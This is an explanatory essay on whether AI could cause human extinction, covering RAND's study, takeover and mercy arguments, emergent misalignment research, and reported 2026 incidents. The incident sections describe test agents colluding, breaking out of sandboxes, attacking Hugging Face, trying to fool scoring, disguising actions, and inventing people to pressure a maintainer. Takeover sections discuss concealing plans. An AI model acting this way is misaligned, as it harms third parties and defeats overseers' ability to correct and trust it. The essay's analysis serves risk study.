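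Pandemics did seem a plausible extinction threat, but the team couldn't determine whether they were a likely one. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% to leave fewer than 5,000. The main obstacle to killing that many is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger.

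Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team called deliberately heating the planet far beyond that "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but found it unclear how AI would help cause it. In all three cases, they considered extinction implausible unless someone or something was deliberately trying to cause it. In Vermeer's summary, killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, but it isn't absurd to say one could.

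### The four things an AI would need

RAND concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction if it lacked any of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Wide deployment gives more people the chance to give an AI the aim of causing extinction, though it doesn't give any particular system that aim by itself. A perfectly obedient AI would have that aim if its user wanted everyone dead. Such users are rare, but a billion people will include more of them than a thousand. Vermeer also thinks someone could unintentionally build a system that met all four conditions.

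Control of physical systems depends much more on deployment, since an AI wouldn't have to break into a factory it already ran. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky compares a large number of AI systems without bodies to a population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as humanity and growing fast. These people try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about the AI systems as they would about the other planet. The comparison makes enormous damage easy to believe, but it supports extinction less well, since an attack through the internet would do least harm to people who live without it.

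A plan becomes harder to conceal as more people know about it. Suppose each human helper has a one in 1,000 chance per year of exposing the plan. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 1% with ten helpers and 63% with 1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI can out-persuade champion debaters suggests that recruiting helpers may not be the difficult part. Automation would reduce the number of helpers needed, but widespread AI would also give defenders more systems to search for suspicious orders and payments.

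Most present uses of AI do nothing to help it keep running without people. The RAND team, in a passage about pandemics quoted by The Sociable, expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if enough people died. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of arguments about AI risk, includes the argument that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself. An AI that brought down civilisation at that stage would stop running, while some people would survive.

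AI's dependence on human labor seems to be the best reason to doubt that extinction could come soon after the first superintelligent system. To end that dependence, machines would have to mine ore, generate power, make chips and repair one another, and people would see that industry being built. But the dependence may not last, because a patient AI could cooperate until the industry was finished, and companies have their own reasons to build it.

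Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions as if they were independent could understate the risk, because one development might meet several of them at once. The same is true of Carlsmith's premises. A fully automated economy, for example, would give AI control of physical systems, reduce its need for human helpers and let it run without human maintenance.

### What changes once people have lost control

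*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a rebuttal by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND left out the most important scenario, in which AI first takes control and can then cause extinction. Conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could bring about extinction by any means and over any period.

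The Dutch could surrender expecting to live under occupation, whereas people who knew that surrender meant death would have much less reason to stop fighting. But an AI wouldn't have to reveal its plans, so the example still supports the claim that taking control is easier than killing everyone.

If humans lost control of AI, RAND's conditions would also be much easier to meet. An AI in command of governments and industry would already have the physical systems, would have little need to hide, and could spend centuries building machines that maintain themselves. It might not even need to aim for extinction. RAND ruled out accidentally heating the planet enough to cause extinction, partly because anyone doing it would have to hide it from human observers. If nobody could intervene, heat and pollution from AI-run industry could kill people as a by-product, as in Critch's version of the displacement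 scenario.

RAND has considered loss of control in other work, such as *Infinite Potential*, which summarises four runs of an exercise where participants advised the US president on how to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. But the extinction study's reassuring conclusions mostly concern a world where people can still notice and resist an attack.

The Observatory also asks why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of attack that people have already thought of. It doubts that anyone can predict the choices of a system vastly more intelligent than humans. One reader answered that even such a system would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a tool that RAND had missed. Without an example, nobody can assess or refute an unknown method. The Observatory concedes that calculations would do little to prove or disprove such a scenario.

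Someone in 1900 who tried to list every way of destroying a city would have missed nuclear weapons, so the lack of a known method for killing everyone doesn't show that none exists. Still, an unknown method would also have to reach everyone, which would be hard because people are numerous and spread out. The possibility of unknown methods is a good reason not to rule out extinction from AI, but it isn't evidence that AI could cause it.

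### Recovery after a collapse

A disaster that left survivors could still end in extinction if they failed to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat this as a separate step that needs its own argument. Applied to extinction alone, their equation is

P(catastrophe followed by extinction) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q),

where Q is the chance of avoiding extinction if the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe has a 10% chance and Q is 98%, the result is 0.2%. The equation is just the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no data or estimates to put into it. But it does make clear that an argument about how AI could bring down civilisation supports only the 10%.

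In another passage that The Sociable quotes, RAND's team warned that a population of a few thousand survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. The risk of extinction could therefore still be high, even though RAND's figure might suggest that Q is close to 100%. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, says that some past cataclysms might wipe people out if they happened now.

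The danger depends partly on how long the population stays small. If 5,000 people found one another and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would number a million after about 530 years. The total risk of dying out before then would be about 5% if the risk were 1% per century, and 43% if it were 10% per century. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The survivors also might not find one another. If 99.99% of people died at random, a city of a million would have only 100 people left.

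These figures also assume that the original danger has passed. Survivors could start again if the AI stopped working when the power failed, but an AI that could run without people could prevent them from rebuilding or use the land they needed. The ability of small groups to recover therefore offers much less protection once AI can maintain itself.

### Whether an AI would spare people

Suppose that a misaligned AI has taken control and no longer needs people. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that if it is completely indifferent to them, it will kill them. It could use the energy in living things. It could also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), blocking Earth's sunlight. And people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, so killing them would be safer than leaving them alone.

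Some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress reply that the Solar System is big enough for an AI to leave Earth alone. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that left Earth its sunlight would lose almost nothing. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers that an AI would still need a reason to give up even that much. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't hand over $77 just because he can easily afford it. People could trade for the sunlight only if they could offer something the AI couldn't get elsewhere with fewer resources.

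Yudkowsky's argument also requires an AI that wants nearly all the sunlight. He expects one because companies train AI to be persistent, and his example is a security test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1. The model was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 found another fault, used it to start a new copy of the program, and got the answer that way. This is weak evidence that an AI would want nearly all the sunlight, since a system could try everything to win a contest and then stop. Yudkowsky's argument from competition is better. If one company built an AI that was content with little, he argues, that company or a rival would go on to build a more ambitious and more profitable one.

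Paul Christiano replied to Soares that how much an AI would give up by sparing people does matter, because it determines how little the AI would have to care about them to do so. He guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping Earth habitable would mostly just delay it, probably by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on other goals from which they gain little. Christiano thought an AI could easily end up caring slightly about the civilisation that built it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought Soares had failed to explain why it should be even that high.

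Christiano's main worry was conflict between AI systems, in which one that paused for a few days to protect people could lose a large share of everything to a rival. Greater capability could make a takeover more likely but less deadly. A weak AI might kill many people because it had no safer way to win, whereas a very powerful one could take control without killing them.

Soares replied that his post was only about an AI completely indifferent to people. He thinks making an AI care even a little about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also thinks an AI with a slight preference for something like humans might replace them with a version it liked better, just as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. But he said he hadn't thought much about whether humanity might have a small future on an asteroid or in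 an alien zoo, and wasn't arguing against it with high confidence. He cares mainly about what happens to the wider universe.

According to a comment on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the researcher Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano "approximately in full". He objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die needs good grounds. He also denied that fear of a rival superintelligence would force an AI to kill people, since it would have the resources to assign several AI guards to every person. Shulman's objection matters a great deal here because an AI that kept a few thousand people in a zoo would not have caused human extinction.

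### Putting numbers on mercy

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimated in the discussion of Soares's post that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people. If it did, he thought there was a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely after a takeover. He later said he had come to think both outcomes notably less likely.

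In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he puts extinction after a takeover at about 25% and expects about half of the people then alive to die. He counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years, and he counts some forced changes to people's minds as death. His estimate has three parts:

| How everyone might die | Chance after a takeover |
|---|---|
| AI-run industry expands and makes Earth unliveable | 15% |
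| AI kills people in order to win or keep power | 5% (if industry hasn't already caused extinction) |
| AI actively wants to kill people or change them drastically | 4% |

The 15% depends heavily on his guess of an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive might come from its training, in which people feature prominently. It might also come from a deal, for example with an alien civilisation that would offer the AI something in return for human survival.

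A small motive to spare people might still not be enough. An AI that cares equally about each of the next ten billion years loses about one part in 120 billion of what it values if it is delayed by a month. An impatient AI that values each year 10% less than the one before loses about 0.8%, which is roughly a billion times as much. Greenblatt also thinks that rival AI systems might fail to agree on sparing people, or that an AI might never act on the motive, since people and organisations are bad at acting on their smallest priorities.

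One reader accepted much of this reasoning but gave only a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little, mostly because of possible trade with aliens. The reader thought that a takeover probably wouldn't happen if developers managed to instil real concern for people. Greenblatt says that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, so using the reader's figure in his argument would put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 85% or more. Someone who thinks a takeover is 10% likely would then put the chance of extinction at 8.5% or more, compared with 2.5% using Greenblatt's figure.

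Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano has observed an AI system with that much power, so both figures are guesses. Yudkowsky is right that the Solar System's size doesn't protect anyone from an indifferent AI, and Christiano is right that a very small amount of concern for people could be enough to protect them. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have that concern. In September 2024, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* described the dispute as still feeling unresolved and called for more explicit debate.

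### Findings that would move each side

People who doubt that AI could kill everyone should become less confident if mines, power stations and chip factories start running and repairing themselves for years without human help. It would be even stronger evidence if specialists privately examined a complete scenario and could not find a flaw in it, because that would refute RAND's hypothesis.

People who think AI could kill everyone should worry less if machines still needed human maintenance as AI improved in other ways, or if governments closed off the routes that RAND identified. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that heat the planet most and improving pandemic surveillance, which would also protect people against human attackers. He opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people value its benefits and that the catastrophe is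 highly uncertain. That conclusion depends on how much risk people should accept, which his team can't settle by studying how AI could kill everyone.

Researchers could also test whether AI systems will give up a little progress toward their goals to protect people. Suppose a system runs a simulated factory and can raise output by 0.1% by taking a nearby village's drinking water, and nobody has told it to care about the village. Christiano's view would gain support if systems kept leaving the water alone as they became more capable, including when they believed that the village was real and that nobody was watching. A system might leave the water alone only because it suspected a test, so researchers would also need to examine its internal workings. Soares's view would gain support if heavier training for output made systems stop protecting the village, or if a system took the water and altered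 the village's gauge to show a full tank.

Experiments with several competing AI systems would provide evidence about Christiano's main worry. If the systems reliably agreed to leave the water alone, even when each could gain by taking it first, a race between AI systems would look less deadly. If one system taking the water were usually enough to make the others follow, AI systems might end up killing people even if each would prefer to spare them.

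## How often AI behaviour has surprised its makers and forecasters

Researchers would have to run such experiments because nobody can tell from an AI system's design whether it would take the village's water. Trial and error gives developers a good chance of finding a dangerous aim while they can still correct it, provided AI systems rarely surprise them. It offers much less protection if surprises are common and developers are slow to notice them.

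A system can surprise people by what it is able to do, or by what it does with its abilities. If a company's chess program beats a grandmaster a year earlier than the company expected, the company misjudged the program's capability. If the program instead wins by altering the file that records where the pieces are, the company misjudged its conduct, even if it measured the program's playing strength perfectly.

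### Do new abilities appear without warning?

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Its average error, called the loss, falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, so they can estimate a model's loss before building it. Predicting what a model with that loss will be able to do is much harder.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. If dangerous abilities arrived like this, a developer could train a somewhat larger model and find that it could help design a pathogen, even though earlier models had shown no sign of that ability.

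Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score the answers creates the jump. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If an answer counts only when every step is right, the chance of a correct answer is *p*^30.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all 30 steps are right |
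|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

A plot of correct steps shows steady improvement, but if only fully correct answers count, the ability seems to appear almost from nothing once step accuracy passes 90%. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored addition problems by counting correct digits, they found that larger models got progressively more digits right.

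Strict scoring probably explains many of the jumps, but the strict score is often the one that matters. A payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't arrive, and a computer attack that needs 30 steps usually fails if any step fails. Even a smooth trend in step accuracy gives only a loose forecast of success on the whole task. If someone predicts a step accuracy of 97%, give or take two points, the chance of completing all 30 steps could be from 21% to 74%.

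Wei and colleagues had considered strict scoring themselves and thought it was only part of the explanation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a later study by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only after the loss falls below a certain level, and that more gradual scoring doesn't remove this threshold.

Later attempts to predict performance on particular tasks have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which performance falls and then rises as models grow. It concludes that well-chosen scoring reduces this irregularity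 but doesn't eliminate it.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It describes a neural network that uses the early part of a model's training to forecast the rest. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, 44% lower than a widely used method's, and it ranked competing designs correctly 76.6% of the time. But it needs early scores on a known list of tasks, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test for. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) also cites a claim that nobody can reliably forecast performance on a task until some model does better than chance on it.

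Overall capability has been easier to predict. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and estimated from data up to December 2025 that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best model of September 2026 would have scored about 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. This close match is evidence against the claim that AI progress is simply unpredictable. But the trend can change, as it did in April 2024, when the index's growth rate rose by about 90%, and forecasts of particular dates and benchmark scores have a more uneven record.

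### A surprise about conduct

An index of a system's capabilities can't show how the system will use them. The best-known example of unexpected behaviour comes from an experiment that Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported in February 2025. Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

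The researchers wanted to know whether a model can accurately describe how further training has changed it. They took GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, and trained it on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. The model then wrote insecure code and, when asked, rated that code's security at 15 out of 100. It also rated its own alignment at 40, which prompted the researchers to ask about other subjects. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, but it told a user who was tired of her husband to poison him, praised the Nazis, and said that AIs should enslave humans.

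The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. The model gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, gave none unless the researchers asked it for code.

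*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict this result in a pre-registered survey, meaning one whose plan the researchers had fixed in advance. This is better evidence than people's recollections of having been surprised, because almost any result can look obvious once it is known.

Other groups have since produced the effect in many ways, often at higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports, and found misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. More surprisingly, the training data needn't be harmful. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a model trained only to express unusual aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder music. Of its 918 coherent answers,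 54 (5.9%) were misaligned, compared with about 4% in another group's experiment with bad code. A company that screened its training data for dangerous content would have had no reason to remove such preferences.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

Researchers can now predict parts of the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found internal patterns that indicate whether a model will behave this way, including one that corresponds to a toxic character. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

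Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, went further and used the model as it was before harmful training to predict how malicious its later answers would be. They collected 822 questions that a model could answer maliciously, and measured how closely the original model's internal representation of each question resembled its representation of the training data. The closer the resemblance, the more malicious the later answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. The rate of misalignment also fell sharply when the team rewrote bad medical advice in the training data as computer code without changing its content.

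That is a strong result, but the figure probably overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues report the correlation from the layer of each model where it was highest, and they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20, which smooths out much of the variation. An AI judge scored the answers for malice, and its scores correlated at only about 0.6 with those of human raters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before training could predict its alignment scores afterwards, so the evidence for the basic idea doesn't depend on one team's choices.

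Some reassuring results have turned out to be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to correct the model's behaviour, and the second round of bad advice didn't undo the correction, so the repair looked quick and permanent. Then the team noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, they could make the corrected model misbehave again.

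Li and colleagues' method can predict where misbehaviour will spread if someone already suspects a particular set of training data. In 2024 nobody had a reason to measure the distance between insecure code and marriage advice. Emergent misalignment is now more predictable than it was, but the explanation came after the surprise, and developers of more capable systems would need one before the behaviour appears.

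### Two incidents in July 2026

Betley's model only wrote alarming sentences. In July 2026 AI agents took unauthorised action against real organisations.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. Some tasks may have been impossible; OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of the company's models. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but some found ways to communicate with one another and to reach outside systems. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198.

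Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents from inside the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give the others information.

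According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents needed only four hours to find a method of cheating that worked on every task. But they spent days looking for a way to fool the scoring program, because they expected it to check how they had obtained each flag. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. Even after the attack, investigators needed access to the agents' written reasoning to work out what the agents were trying to do.

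Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to join. Others had doubts and then dropped them. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead when another agent sent it "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

METR's account has limits. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents had disguised some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The main facts don't depend on small details in the transcripts, but estimates of how common a particular motive was might depend on them.

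Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

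Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%), 1 of the 35 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with other models. These rates are rough, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Even so, models trained for much the same purposes seem to have behaved quite differently under the same conditions, and a forecast for "AI agents" in general would have missed that difference.

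AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear impossible to succeed within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond their task in runs where they had all the information they needed.

### Who was surprised, and by what

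Theorists had predicted the general kind of behaviour. About a decade earlier, OpenAI had published an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. An AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The 2026 agents also gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, much as Bostrom, in his argument about instrumental convergence, said systems with many different goals would. Resistance to shutdown also follows from his argument, and researchers described it years before anyone observed it in tests.

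A prediction this general is easy to make but hard to use. An insurer can be sure that some of its customers will crash their cars this year without knowing which ones or how much damage each crash will do. Similarly, OpenAI couldn't have predicted, just from knowing that AI systems sometimes cheat, that hundreds of separate agents would join forces against another company. AISI had expected its agents to try unusual routes, but says that their behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

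OpenAI also had more specific warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. A later company review of the training of a model that contributed to the one mainly responsible for the breach found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both increased during training. Some of the surprise therefore came from poor communication and monitoring inside the company, which are easier to fix than ignorance of how AI systems work. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than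 a day before the breach.

This fits poorly with the normal-technology position, in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect a company to withdraw a misbehaving robot the same day. OpenAI's staff first saw the unauthorised behaviour about eight weeks before the company connected its agents to the attack, even though the agents did little to hide from people. AISI responded much faster, stopping its test within about an hour of the first alert, but by then the agents had been acting without permission for up to three days.

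Nobody can say what percentage of the time AI behaviour surprises its makers, because surprises lead to papers and news reports while expected behaviour attracts little attention. In AISI's exercise, investigators found no unauthorised action in 112 of the 122 runs. The known cases do show that serious surprises happen, including at organisations that are looking for them.

### How far the incidents bear on extinction

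None of these agents was trying to kill anyone. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the agents' own messages are mostly about passing a test. This is some evidence against the idea that training gives systems alien aims, since passing tests is very close to what developers train them to do. But the agents attacked a company because it was in the way of a better score, which supports another part of the superintelligence case, the claim that a system can do harm in pursuit of an aim that has nothing to do with harming people.

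The incidents also fell far short of RAND's conditions for extinction. The agents controlled no factories or weapons. A volunteer programmer saw through the invented identities. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, and those runs were on computers that OpenAI owned, powered and maintained. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of human control, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. The events of July fit both findings. OpenAI now says that present capabilities create "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", but a loss of control can be temporary, lasting two weeks, for example.

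Test conditions also make such behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. When OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software its customers get, its model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold. But with enough copies running, even rare violations would happen every day, and someone would have to find the serious ones.

The incidents are most relevant to whether developers would notice misaligned behaviour in time to correct it. In both cases people noticed, and both organisations then tightened their controls. Future agents that focused on deceiving human investigators rather than a scoring program would be harder to catch.

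Unpredictable conduct doesn't by itself favour either side on what would happen after an AI takeover. If training can produce unintended cruelty, it might also produce unintended kindness, as with the agents that refused to join the attack. Anyone nearly certain that a superintelligent AI would or wouldn't kill everyone is claiming to predict the conduct of a far more capable system than the ones that surprised OpenAI and AISI.

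### What greater predictability would look like

The most convincing evidence would be forecasts that researchers record before they train or test a system. For example, a company might publish a prediction that its next model will take unauthorised actions in 2% of impossible tasks. If an independent group then found a rate of 20%, the company's method would have failed. Accurate predictions across several generations of models would show that the method worked. The forecasts should also include behaviour that researchers expect not to appear, because otherwise a forecaster could do well by predicting problems in every case.

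Researchers could also repeat the expert survey on emergent misalignment with new experiments. If experts could reliably tell real results from invented ones before seeing the data, their understanding would have improved. A harder test of Li and colleagues' method would be to find, in a large collection of ordinary training data, the few datasets that cause misbehaviour nobody had yet observed.

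Investigators of an incident would need to find its causes as well as describe what happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. If a company removed the suspected cause, retrained the model and saw the behaviour disappear as predicted, that would be much stronger evidence of the cause than a plausible explanation written afterwards.

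All of these tests rely on a system behaving the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. AISI says it can't yet be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Until researchers can settle that, a good record of predicting behaviour in tests could still be a poor guide to behaviour outside them. They could check by taking models that many companies already rely on and comparing their rates of misconduct in tests and in ordinary use.

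## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

People have published dates for human-level AI since 1950, so forecasts of when AI will reach some level have a much longer record than forecasts of how it will behave. Forecasts of test scores go back only a few years, but they are easier to check because anyone can look up the actual score.

### Dates for human-level AI, 1950 to 2012

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examines 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had collected from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

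The forecasts came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong converted each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the stated year if someone gave it a 50% probability. A few people had forecast only a weaker kind of AI or a superintelligence, and he left those dates unchanged because he found about as many of one as of the other. Some conversions required judgement. For example, "within thirty years", written in 1980, becomes 2010 if read as a deadline and 1995 if read as a range.

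Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 predictions by people with relevant expertise, such as AI researchers and software developers, with 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, which gives some support to the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. The experts' dates were often 50 years apart. Nothing in the pattern of dates distinguished the experts from the non-experts.

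Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that enthusiasts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they followed much the same pattern as the rest. Two early forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala cite were also premature. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a computer could pass for a person with 30% of judges in a written conversation. In a 1970 article, the journalist Brad Darrach described AI as imminent.

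The failed forecasts are less damning than they look, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012 and so only dates that were too early could be shown to be wrong. A prediction of 2090 may be just as wrong, but nobody can check it yet. Experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, but this doesn't show that they are equally accurate. Journalists may have got their dates from experts, and Armstrong and Sotala accept that the experts could still prove more accurate. The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence that their forecasts are unreliable, because if two dates are 50 years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more.

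Someone who predicted AGI in "20 years" merely out of habit could even turn out to be right. In 2010, that prediction meant 2030, a date that many well-informed people now take seriously.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the group behind Grace and colleagues' survey, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them in what year the chance of high-level machine intelligence will reach 50%, using the strict definition that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

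The median answer in surveys of researchers was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Sarma and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 survey. About 700 researchers from two leading venues took part in 2022, and 2,778 from six venues took part in 2023.

The latest round of the AI Impacts survey, run in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, gave a forecast of 2042. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients answered. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its respondents.

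The expected wait fell from 45 years in the first survey to 18 in the latest. Eight years of that 27-year drop come from the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 come from respondents forecasting an earlier date.

The change of mind shows that events surprised the researchers. It may also show that they were slow to react. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now, so nobody should be able to predict which way a good forecaster will revise next. The survey median has moved earlier three times in a row. That would happen one time in eight if each move were equally likely to go either way, so it is only weak evidence of slowness. The change from two venues to six may also have contributed to these moves.

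But the change doesn't show that 2042 is a better estimate than 2061. The machines in question don't exist yet, so the 2016 respondents could still be right and every later revision wrong. Both of the latest medians also fall 16 to 25 years after their surveys, a range that was common among the expert and amateur predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied.

The forecast year from a survey depends partly on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. In a simplified example of combining answers, if three people give 2030, 2040 and 2100 as their 50% dates, the median is 2040 but the average is 2057.

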